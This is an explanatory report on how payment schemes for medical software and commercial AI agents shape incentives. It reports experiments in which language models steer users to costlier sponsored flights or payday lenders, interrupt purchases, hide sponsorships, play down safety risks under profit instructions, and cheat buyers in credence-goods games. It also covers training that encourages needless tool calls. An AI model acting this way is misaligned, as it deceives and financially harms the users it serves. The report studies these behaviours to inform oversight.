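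Refusal rates seem to have varied widely. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, in Washington, refused more than it approved. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Virtix and Innovaccer worked under the same payment formula, so the formula alone cannot explain how often they refused. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), so more than half of the requests that initially failed were later approved.

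Doctors have described some refusals that look like errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that the company refused a request because of numbness, although the patient's file stated four times that the patient had none. Doctors suspected that AI had invented details in some refusals, but the head of the Oklahoma company said he had not heard of any such case. Some patients have looked for ways around the checks. One Oklahoma farmer was considering going to Kansas for his injections, and a patient in New Jersey went to a hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived.

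Neprash said that the study could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so a 15% fall could be either a success or a failure. The savings may also be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on WISeR services, and that much of the growth in spending on them comes from rising prices, which prior authorization does not control.

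In July the Senate voted 50–46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

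## From paid prescribing alerts to agents sold by the action, 2016 to 2026

WISeR pays technology companies when they refuse care. In an earlier case, an opioid maker paid a software company to encourage prescriptions through a message that doctors saw while treating patients.

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping medical records. Advertising helped pay for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The company also sold alerts, messages suggesting that the doctor ask a question, run a test or consider a treatment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how one alert came about.

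In 2013 Practice Fusion began talking to an opioid maker that the document calls Pharma Co. X. In later charges, the U.S. Department of Justice named Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, as the company that paid. The two companies first considered screening patients for their risk of abusing opioids, but they dropped that idea and designed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which work over many hours. Purdue's leading product was labeled only for severe, long-term pain that other treatments could not control.

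Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. They presented such figures in person but kept them out of the written proposal. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700 under a contract that began in March 2016. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of Purdue's products.

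Purdue's marketing staff reviewed drafts of the alert and asked for it to list extended-release opioids among the treatments. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change. That same March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they used opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read this advice and left it out of the alert.

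The alert went live in July 2016 and had three stages. It first prompted the doctor to record a pain score. If a patient had repeatedly scored four or more out of ten, or had chronic pain, it suggested a pain questionnaire. It then prompted the doctor to choose a follow-up plan from an alphabetical menu of nine options. Opioids, including extended-release ones, came between physical therapy and "pain resolved". No brand name appeared on the menu, and a doctor could easily have taken it for neutral medical advice.

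By the spring of 2019 the alert had appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not, and Practice Fusion admitted that the alert had led to additional prescriptions. The comparison can't show how many, because the later stages of the alert appeared only for patients in pain, whose doctors would have prescribed more opioids anyway. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release drugs. It also showed that patients on those drugs were the least likely to report that their pain had eased, with only 39% improving. Those patients may have been sicker to begin with, but the programme continued despite the finding.

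In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for breaking the Anti-Kickback Statute. The rest settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen other paid alerts and false statements to get the software certified. An independent organisation must now approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion uses it.

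Purdue paid a fixed sum, so Practice Fusion earned nothing directly from each additional prescription. A rule against per-prescription fees, like Medicare's ban on per-click leases, would not have covered the deal. The incentive came from the sale, because Purdue would only buy an alert it expected to increase prescriptions. Prosecutors could prove this from emails. A company that simply tried several AI models and kept the one that brought in the most money might leave much less evidence. Doctors also had to write each prescription themselves, whereas an agent with permission to place orders could do so without that step.

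### What hospitals count as a return on AI

Bayer, which sells products for medical imaging, built a calculator to estimate the financial return on radiology AI for a hospital that treats strokes. It projected a return of 451% over five years, or 791% if the hospital also counted the value of radiologists' time, according to Health & Medicine Week's *Studies in the Area of Artificial Intelligence Reported from Bayer* (2024). The benefits included revenue from follow-up scans, hospital stays and procedures for patients whose disease the AI had found. The number of extra treatments affected the projected return most.

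Bayer's study described this extra care as necessary, and much of it could be. *AI Radiology ROI Calculator Study Projects 451 Percent ROI Over Five Years* (Hall, 2024) reports a projected 470 additional diagnoses of bleeding inside the skull, which can be fatal if doctors miss it. But the projection assumes that the follow-up is needed, and a hospital would earn the same revenue if it were not. In the earlier scan model, software that flags every patient above 0.05 earns the clinic more money than software that flags only those above 0.15. A hospital that chose software by its financial return would tend to buy the one with the lower threshold.

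A neurology practice made a similar calculation for an AI system that answers its phones and costs $2,000 a month. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* counts income from new patients and their later tests, including MRI scans, towards the system's return. Patients whose calls used to go unanswered may well have needed those tests. The practice had not yet precisely compared its revenue before and after installing the system, so the size of the return is uncertain.

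*Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a systematic review that found few studies of AI's cost-effectiveness, and those studies often did not reflect real practice. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, AI can save money by reducing repeat or unnecessary scans, and it tends to pay off best when its price is fixed rather than based on use. However, a hospital that bills for each scan has little reason to want fewer of them.

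AI note-taking software affects the bill in a less visible way. It listens to a visit and drafts the medical record, which has to support the complexity the doctor bills for. Suppose a doctor adjusts a patient's diabetes and blood pressure drugs but is too busy to write down the blood pressure change. If the software records both changes, the doctor can correctly bill for work that used to go unpaid. If it also records an assessment of a knee that the patient only mentioned on the way out, the bill is inflated.

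Average billed complexity rises in both cases, so a rise after a clinic adopts the software does not show which one happened. In a fair test, reviewers would check each billed item against a recording of the visit. They would need to do the same for notes that doctors wrote unaided, since those also contain omissions and exaggerations. Medical imaging is a poor guide here because an extra scan requires somebody to scan the patient, while software can add a line to a note without changing the patient's care.

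### Charging by the conversation, the action or the user

Companies outside medicine now buy agents directly, often to answer their customers' questions. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, however simple or complex the request. In May 2025 it introduced a price of $0.10 per action, which buyers pay in credits (Salesforce, 2025). An action is a function the agent runs on Salesforce's platform to get information or perform a task. Replies that need no action are free.

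Salesforce does best with short conversations when it charges $2 for each one, because it bears the cost of any extra steps, but at $0.10 an action it earns more when the agent does more. Salesforce gives the example of a customer who asks how two products differ and then books a meeting. This might take three to six actions and cost $0.30 to $0.60. The charge would reach $2 only at twenty actions. But an agent that takes six actions earns Salesforce twice as much as one that reaches the same result in three.

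In another example, from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, an agent schedules repair visits using five actions, one of which is a second lookup of available appointment times. With 600 visits a month, the second lookup accounts for $60 of a $300 bill. It costs the same whether the customer asked for a different day or the first lookup returned too few times.

Some actions cost more than others. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists an action during a voice call at 30 credits, or $0.15 at the list price. Some customers also pay for each prompt, a request to a language model, at rates from 2 credits for a basic one to 16 for an advanced one. If Salesforce's margin is larger on advanced prompts, it earns more when an agent uses them for simple questions, which is the problem of unequal margins from the credence-goods game.

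Salesforce later added licences that let employees use agents without a charge for each action. In August 2026 these started at $125 per user per month, the price of 1,250 actions bought individually. Under such a licence, Salesforce earns nothing from an additional action but still pays for the computing. Like capitation in medicine, this rewards doing less, for instance by using a cheaper model. Salesforce also offers a $5 licence, but customers who buy it still pay for each action. In September Salesforce announced new Core, Advanced and Max editions, according to クラウド Watch's *Salesforce、エンタープライズ向けAI「Agentforce」の新エディションを発表* (2026).

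Unlike a patient, a business that buys Agentforce can design many of the agent's steps itself, and it has a reason to keep them few because it pays for them. But Salesforce supplies the ready-made actions and the software that runs them. If a ready-made action takes three steps where one would do, the business may not know that a shorter version was possible.

### Who decides that a case is resolved

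Under outcome pricing, a vendor charges only when an agreed result is reached, so it earns nothing for extra steps. Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 for each conversation its customer-service agent resolves, however many actions the agent takes. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin on 10 September 2026 (Salesforce, 2026).

According to *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), a resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped" after the agent's last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. When a business uses the agent with another company's help desk, a resolution is assumed after 24 hours of silence. The business therefore pays $0.99 for a customer who finds the answer useless and leaves, the same as for a satisfied one.

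Fin limits this by not charging if the agent's last message was a question, or if the agent notices that the customer is frustrated and passes the case to a person. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but this would not cover a customer who gives up and telephones the business instead. With one setting, the business can pay even after a customer has asked for a person. Sher explains that if the agent responds by collecting more information and the customer then goes silent, the conversation still counts as resolved.

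Salesforce introduced a similar scheme in 2026 for its Help Agent, at $2 a resolution. It advertises that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But Prasad Raje, who runs the product, told Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* that a conversation of at least two turns counts as resolved after two hours of silence, or ten minutes on a voice call, if the customer gives no feedback and does not ask for a person. When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce cannot see why customers leave.

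These definitions reward closing cases early. Suppose an agent priced at $0.99 per resolution handles 100 conversations, resolves 70 and passes the other 30 to staff. It brings in $69.30. If it instead gave those 30 customers a vague answer and 10 of them left without replying, it would bring in another $9.90. The business might not object, since it would save staff time on ten difficult cases. The ten customers, who are not party to the contract, would bear most of the loss.

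Salesforce reports that Fin's agent resolves 76% of queries on average, without separating confirmed from assumed resolutions. A business could estimate how many of the assumed resolutions were real by contacting a sample of the customers who stopped replying, or by counting how many later telephoned or returned their purchases. Salesforce offers transcripts if a business disputes a bill, but a transcript that ends when the customer stops replying doesn't show whether the query was resolved. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions as more software companies adopt outcome-based pricing.

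Fin's prices for sales work create a different problem. Fin earns $9.99 if the agent decides that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and passes the person on, but $0.99 if it decides that the person does not meet them. One answer thus pays ten times as much as the other, although the work is probably similar. The business sets the criteria and can later see which of these people bought something, so it has a better check than a patient with a clean scan does. But that check is slow, and a person who meets the criteria may still decide not to buy.

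### Tokens, commissions and advertising

Developers of language models commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so they earn more when an agent reasons at length or rereads a document. A deployer that charges its own customers a flat price has a reason to keep the work short, while one that passes on the token cost with a percentage added earns more when the work is longer. *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that agents also use company resources that do not appear on the token bill, so the bill may understate what an agent costs.

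Agents that help people shop can earn money from the seller. Fin's agent recommends products, but Fin charges the shop the same $0.99 whether or not the customer buys, so it gains nothing by steering a customer towards expensive shoes. With a 5% commission, an agent's deployer would earn $2 on a $40 pair and $4.50 on a $90 pair. If both pairs suited the customer equally well, steering them to the more expensive one would earn the deployer an extra $2.50 and cost the customer an extra $50.

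In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it also listed the availability of Instant Checkout as a factor in ranking merchants that sold the same product, so a merchant that refused to pay the fee could appear lower.

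Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and in October 2025 it announced it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see. Advertising gives a company reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones reveal more about what a person wants and leave more room for ads. It also gives the company reason to recommend whatever the advertiser sells, as Practice Fusion's alert did, whether or not it costs more than the alternatives.

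| How the seller is paid | Example | What earns it more |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | Salesforce, $0.10 | More steps |
| Per conversation | Salesforce, $2 | More conversations, with little work in each |
| Per resolution | Fin, $0.99; Salesforce, $2 | Closing cases early and avoiding handovers to staff |
| Per qualified buyer | Fin, $9.99 | Accepting doubtful buyers |
| Per user | Salesforce, from $125 a month | More licences, with little work for each |
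| Per token | Language models | Longer work |
| Commission | A fee on each purchase | More purchases and costlier ones |
| Advertising or sponsorship | Practice Fusion's alert | Favouring the sponsor and holding people's attention |

The table lists incentives, which a seller may not act on. The strength of each incentive depends on the seller's profit margin. If Salesforce sells an action for $0.10 and spends $0.09 to run it, one more action earns it only a cent.

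### When customers can leave

Salesforce argues that per-action pricing lets customers pay for what they use, so a simple task costs less than a complicated one and a small business can try an agent without a large commitment. Customers with an eligible subscription get 100,000 free credits, enough for 5,000 actions. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* (2025), thought the scheme was fair to both sides because agents use computing power that somebody has to pay for. According to the same article, bills would be more transparent but harder to predict.

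Salesforce compares the scheme to paying a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbour's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn. The comparison works for pricing different jobs, but it is less reassuring about incentives, because a lawyer who bills by the hour also earns more by taking longer.

A business's main protection is that it can replace an agent it thinks is wasteful, which gives sellers that expect this a reason to keep their agents efficient. Patients rarely have as much power over a doctor, because they buy few scans and usually have insurance. A business may run the same task thousands of times a month, so a price difference between two agents is easy to notice and worth acting on.

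But leaving only works if the customer can recognise waste. Salesforce's Digital Wallet tool shows how many credits each customer has used and warns when use passes a chosen level. This would reveal a sudden jump in actions, but not an agent that had taken five actions where three would do since its first day, because the customer would have no lower figure to compare it with. Salesforce also does not let customers use per-action and per-conversation pricing in the same installation, so a business can't easily run the two side by side.

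Contracts can delay a customer's departure. A customer who has paid for a year in advance loses money by leaving after six months. Unused credits expire at the end of the term, so such a customer may even welcome extra actions shortly before then.

A business may also want to keep its records in Salesforce while using another company's agent. In October 2026 The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make businesses register outside agents, as a step towards charging for them. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported that by December, more autonomous agents used credits when they reached Salesforce through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software. A business that switches to a rival's agent can therefore still pay Salesforce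 for what that agent does. Salesforce's purchase of Fin also means that a business moving between the two stays with the same owner.

Being able to switch to another agent protects people least when somebody else chooses the agent. A shop's customers cannot replace the shop's agent, and patients cannot replace the software on their doctor's computer. Practice Fusion's doctors could have switched software, but it was free, so they had no price that might have made them suspicious.

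## Experiments on whether models follow the deployer's profit motive

Practice Fusion had to design its alert screen by screen to serve Purdue's interest, but a company that deploys a language model can tell the model whom to favour and leave the details to it. Experiments since 2025 have tested how models respond to such instructions. Most models shift towards the deployer's interest, though a few barely change, and the deployer's stated wishes seem to matter more than the amount of money at stake.

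### Recommending the more expensive flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the assistant had to suggest one of two economy flights. A sponsoring airline's ticket cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. The model's instructions included requests to favour sponsors, such as "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", but left it free to suggest the cheaper flight. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and level of reasoning.

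Eighteen of the models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast suggested it 83% of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. A user who took the advice would have paid about $750 more, on average, for a similar journey. Two other wordings of the request gave similar results.

The models suggested the sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. The difference may be due to what each user could afford or to the reason for the trip, since the well-off users were mostly travelling for pleasure while the poorer ones had to deal with trouble at home or at work.

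These results could also reflect plain obedience, since the deployer asked for sponsored flights and the models supplied them. In the main test the instructions did not even mention a commission. To find out whether models respond to money, Wu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the company would earn 1%, 10% or 20% of the price of a sponsored ticket. On a $1,350 ticket, that is anything from $13.50 to $270. They also told the model how much money the user had, and fitted this equation to its choices:

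log-odds of suggesting the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's money) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's starting tendency, β is its sensitivity to the user's finances and γ is its sensitivity to the company's earnings. γ corresponds to w, the weight given to the margin in the earlier scan model. A model that followed the company's profit motive would have a large γ and would promote a sponsored flight much more strongly at 20% than at 1%.

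Few models followed the deployer's profit motive. With both effects on a common scale, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ, the response to the commission, of 0.01. GPT-5.1 responded somewhat more to the commission, with a γ of 0.35, but its β was larger, at 0.81. Some models had a γ below zero. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that nearly always suggests the sponsored flight has little room to suggest it more often. That cannot explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which started from a low rate.

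A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gave models the role of a profit-maximiser in a setting where hiding information sometimes preserved an investment's gains and sometimes forfeited them. If the models were pursuing profit, the role should have reduced concealment when hiding information lost money. Instead, in one version of the test, the role raised Gemma's concealment by 12 percentage points when hiding information preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The payoff clearly made some difference, but the models seem to have been partly acting out an idea of how profit-seekers behave. The comparison was exploratory, and checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell below the study's own standard.

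If models respond more to a deployer's wishes than to its profit, asking them to put users first should protect users. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's best interests, most suggested the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini suggested it more, often over 90% of the time.

A more specific request from the user may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up with twelve models, found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations to zero on every OpenAI model tested and by a factor of 47 on open-source models. The follow-up ran far fewer trials per condition than the original study. A table can help users choose between products, but it doesn't help them judge whether an action was needed.

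### Interrupting a purchase and promoting an unneeded service

Two other tests by Wu and colleagues come closer to the problem of extra actions. In the first, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. The model could book the flight or interrupt to bring up the sponsored one. In the second, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve alone. Its instructions were to promote three study services, but only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit.

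| Model | Suggested the more expensive flight | Interrupted a purchase with a sponsored offer | Promoted an unneeded study service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 25% |

The ranges cover different types of user and levels of reasoning. The paper's introduction gives 31% instead of 39% for Gemini 3 Pro's promotion of study services. Its discussion of interruptions gives lower figures for Claude 4.5 Opus than its detailed results do, but even on the lower figures, every model interrupted some purchases.

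A model may resist one kind of pressure but give in to another. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the more expensive flight least often of these four, yet it interrupted most purchases. GPT-5.1 interrupted even more but never promoted a study service. The wording may partly explain this difference, because the study-service instruction included a simple necessity check that GPT-5.1 seems to have applied. The same wording failed when the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at least 60% of those trials.

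Longer reasoning did not reliably help users either. It raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash promoted study services from 13% to 74%.

No model withheld the answer to the maths problem to push the student towards a paid service, which would have been much worse than mentioning one. The models also told no detectable lies about the flights. But when they brought up a sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus left it out at least 95% of the time. The instructions did not require disclosure, but without it a user has no reason to trust the advice less.

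These tests measured only what the assistant wrote, so a user could ignore an unwanted offer and lose just a few seconds. Wu and colleagues did not let the models spend money, and they did not count how many steps the models took. They also compared models with one another instead of with an assistant that had no sponsors, so some of the interruptions might have happened without sponsors. It seems unlikely that many would have, since few users who have picked a $600 flight want to hear about a similar one for $1,300.

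The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and developers have since released others. Results differed so much between models that a deployer would need to test the specific model it uses.

### A profit instruction and doubtful evidence

A deployer may also give its model a general business goal without naming any product to sell. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models review safety documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. In one document, workplace injuries rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the level that required telling the board. A sensible reviewer could have either flagged the increase or accepted it.

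In a third of the 3,600 trials, the model received no objective. In another third, it was told that its primary objective was to maximise the company's profitability, and that it should neither report routine matters nor miss serious ones. The profit instruction cut the share of trials in which models recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The share in which they dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The instruction also led models to rate the same problem as less severe. In the remaining trials, the instruction spelled out the costs of both missing a hazard and making a needless report, and models recommended telling the board in 66.0% of them.

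The effect of the profit instruction again varied widely between models. It made o4-mini about 21 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk, but hardly changed the responses of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

A follow-up with four models tried other objectives. Telling a model to maximise efficiency or growth raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and telling it to maximise profit raised them by 8.3. An instruction to put safety first had almost no effect, which So takes as evidence that the effect depends on the direction of the objective. However, asking for "sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points without mentioning profit. Perhaps reminding a model that it works for a business is enough to make it dismiss more risks.

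Every model warned about clear dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, regardless of its instructions. As with scans, the incentive changed the models' behavior only in doubtful cases, so a test made up of obvious cases would make a model look safer than it is.

The experiment measured warnings, which cost the company money, so the profit instruction made models do less. A model with the same tendency would presumably do more if each action earned money, but the experiment didn't test that. In a version set in healthcare and four other industries, the dismissal rate rose in all five, though the increase in healthcare, from 52.5% to 58.3%, could have been chance.

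### Models as sellers in the credence-goods game

Unlike these tests, the credence-goods game ties the model's own payoff to the treatment it chooses. Erlei and Meub ran 600 one-off markets in which GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and all four buyers. When buyers could not see which treatment they got, sellers given no objective always planned to provide the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one, as did sellers told to maximise their own payoff. Telling sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the combined payoff of buyer and seller, nearly ended the cheating, though sellers given the fairness instruction sometimes overtreated buyers.

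The result for sellers given no objective is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because their instructions still told them to find a strategy for playing the game. A model may take that to mean it should try to win. An assistant in a clinic would not normally receive such an instruction.

Making the treatment visible should help in theory, because sellers can then win buyers' trust by setting equal margins. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff set equal margins, with typical prices of 5 and 9, which earned them 3 on either treatment. But they still cheated, and no buyer visited them. Many buyers visited the sellers with no objective, whose typical prices of 4 and 7 gave them a larger margin on the cheap treatment. The buyers evidently looked for low prices and ignored what the margins implied.

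Playing sixteen rounds did not fix this. When treatment was visible, AI sellers with no objective or a selfish one undertreated at least 97% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. Human sellers in comparable markets undertreated 53% of such buyers, or 36% when buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds.

Erlei had found something similar with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After seeing records of 300 people playing the game, it set equal margins, as people often do, but gave every buyer the cheap treatment. Its prices attracted more human buyers than when it hadn't seen the records, but the buyers ended up slightly worse off. In both experiments, models told to maximise profit cheated even with equal margins, so a deployer that equalises its margins would still need to check what its agent does.

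In both experiments, cheating usually took the form of undertreatment, so neither shows that models will provide too much. They show that the objective a deployer writes can determine whether a seller nearly always cheats or hardly ever does.

A company might reject an honest objective as too expensive. Sellers that aimed for the highest combined payoff often charged less than the treatment cost them and lost money. Fair-minded sellers, however, earned an average of 0.85 per round over sixteen rounds when the treatment was visible, compared with 0.54 for selfish ones.

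Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the model, and tested whether human buyers could use the model's objective to choose among sellers. A small majority of the sellers who used the model picked an objective that took the buyer's payoff into account. When buyers could see these choices, the market reached 74% of its maximum possible income, up from 52% when they could not, and the share of buyers who went to a selfish agent fell from 53% to 11%.

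Disclosure helped less when sellers could only use a selfish agent. The share of buyers who bought from any seller fell from 70% to 56% with disclosure, and the market became no more efficient.

Disclosure worked better here than in the coin-jar experiment, probably because buyers could choose another seller. The disclosed objective was also the agent's real one. Outside a laboratory, a deployer could publish one objective and give its agent another. It might be tempted to, because sellers in the experiment earned the most when their agents were selfish and buyers did not know it.

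### A chatbot that favoured tests

The experiments described above took place in simulations or games, but *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a chatbot's advice changed real medical care, using a randomised trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. Half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors received a link to a chatbot that would discuss their symptoms before the visit. The main analysis covered 11,666 visits.

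The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests with less caution than medicines. When it mentioned a test, it recommended it without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. It usually brought up tests itself, since patients mentioned them in 8.5% of their messages, compared with 58% of the chatbot's replies.

Patients who received the chatbot link were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have a test, against an average of 23%, and 4.6 points less likely to get a prescription, against an average of 87%. Only 17% had used the chatbot. If the link had no effect on those who didn't use it, using the chatbot raised testing by about 16 points and cut prescribing by about 27. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Total spending did not change measurably.

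Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's lean toward tests to liability. A developer may face a lawsuit if its model recommends a harmful medicine, but the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. The trial did not test this explanation directly. Six widely used models from more than one company, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same lean when they answered the same patients' opening messages. They recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions.

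The trial cannot show that models follow a profit motive, because profit was not the suspected cause. But it does show that a tendency in an AI's advice can change how many tests patients get, even when a doctor makes every decision. Some of the extra tests may have been useful, and patients may have needed some of the prescriptions they didn't get.

The hospital may also have benefited without asking for anything. Chinese public hospitals earn more when they provide more services, but they are not allowed to mark up the medicines they sell. Such a hospital could benefit financially from a chatbot that moves patients from medicines to tests, and would then have little reason to correct that tendency.

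### The missing comparison of payment schemes

Nobody seems to have published a field study that compares the same AI agent under two payment schemes, as Hemenway and colleagues did for the doctors at Health Stop. Companies that deploy agents have the necessary records but rarely release them. *TourMart* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting whether travel assistants steer people towards higher commissions, reports that there is no public measure of how a deployed assistant's recommendations affect users' welfare. Companies do compare versions of their assistants, but they typically count bookings, which doesn't show whether the assistant found the traveller a better hotel or steered them to one that paid a higher commission.

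The study would be hard to design because a doctor knows about a new bonus, while an agent usually has no information about how its deployer bills unless its instructions include it. If a company gave all its customers the same agent but charged a random half of them for each action and the other half a monthly fee, the agent might well take the same number of actions for both groups. The payment scheme would be more likely to have an effect later, when the company's staff chose a model, wrote its instructions and decided which faults to fix. The study would therefore have to follow many deployers for months, let them adjust their agents, and ask reviewers who did not know the payment scheme to judge which actions had been necessary.

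Reviewers would also need to see the questions an agent asked. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a shopping platform could favour a product through its questions alone. If the platform earns most from a laptop with a long battery life, its assistant can ask about battery life and never about weight. The part of the system that makes the recommendation then follows the user's answers, with no information about which product the platform favours. An experiment like that of Wu and colleagues, which tells a model about a sponsor and records what it recommends, would not detect this influence.

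Salesforce charges for agents either per action or per user, so its records might allow a rough first comparison of how agents behave under each plan. But customers choose their own plans, and a business that expects its agent to be busy has good reason to prefer the flat per-user fee. Agents on flat fees could therefore take more actions than agents billed per action, even if per-action pricing encouraged extra actions.

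## How training and settings raise the number of actions

An agent can take too many actions even if nobody has told it to earn more. Training may cause this if the developer scores only the final result or accidentally rewards activity. The deployer may also cause it through settings for effort and retries, or by testing several versions and keeping the one that brings in the most revenue. Tests of how models respond to instructions like those in the flight-booking and credence-goods experiments would not detect excess actions that arise in these ways.

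### The price of an action in training

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple score is:

reward = result − c × number of actions

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the amount subtracted from the reward for each action. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) use a formula of this kind to work out when calling a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, raises an agent's expected reward. An extra call does so only if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than c.

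| Price per action | An extra action pays if the chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | rises by more than 5 percentage points |
| 0 | rises at all |
| −0.05 (a bonus) | rises, stays the same or falls by less than 5 points |

If training doesn't penalize an agent for each action, the agent gains from any action that raises its chance of a correct answer, even from 90% to 90.01%, however much of the user's money or time the action takes. Training also does little to remove actions that make no difference, because they don't reduce the agent's reward. If training rewards each action, the agent can gain from actions that make its answers worse.

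A developer who sets c to zero leaves the user's cost out of the decision. The clinic with the largest margin did much the same in the scan model, but here nobody earns a margin.

### Unneeded calls on easy questions

Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models school-level maths problems, with and without a tool for running Python code. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts. When the tool was available, the models still called it an average of 0.93 times per easy problem. The average was 0.53 for a group that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and 1.42 for models that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. On harder problems these averages were only slightly higher, at 0.58 and 1.57, so the number of calls depended very little on whether the model needed the tool.

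Having the tool lowered accuracy on easy problems for 14 of the 16 models. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. Some of the smaller drops may come from how the study chose the easy problems, since a model that was lucky in its first eight attempts would probably do slightly worse in a second set. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Gemini 3's. On harder problems the tool was often very useful, so simply removing it would be a bad remedy.

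Needless tool calls are easy to overlook because the work still gets done. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a set of tasks that included 398 a model could do without tools, such as translating or summarising a text. Qwen3-max completed 96% of these but did only 19% without a tool. GPT-5.5 called a tool in about two-thirds of them, even though it correctly answered "none" for 68% when asked beforehand which tools each task required. Much of its overuse therefore came from failing to act on a correct judgement.

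### How training on results adds calls

To see where the habit came from, Zeng and colleagues tracked models during training that rewarded only right answers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, tool use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, because the model solved 40% of one set of competition problems after training, up from 10% before.

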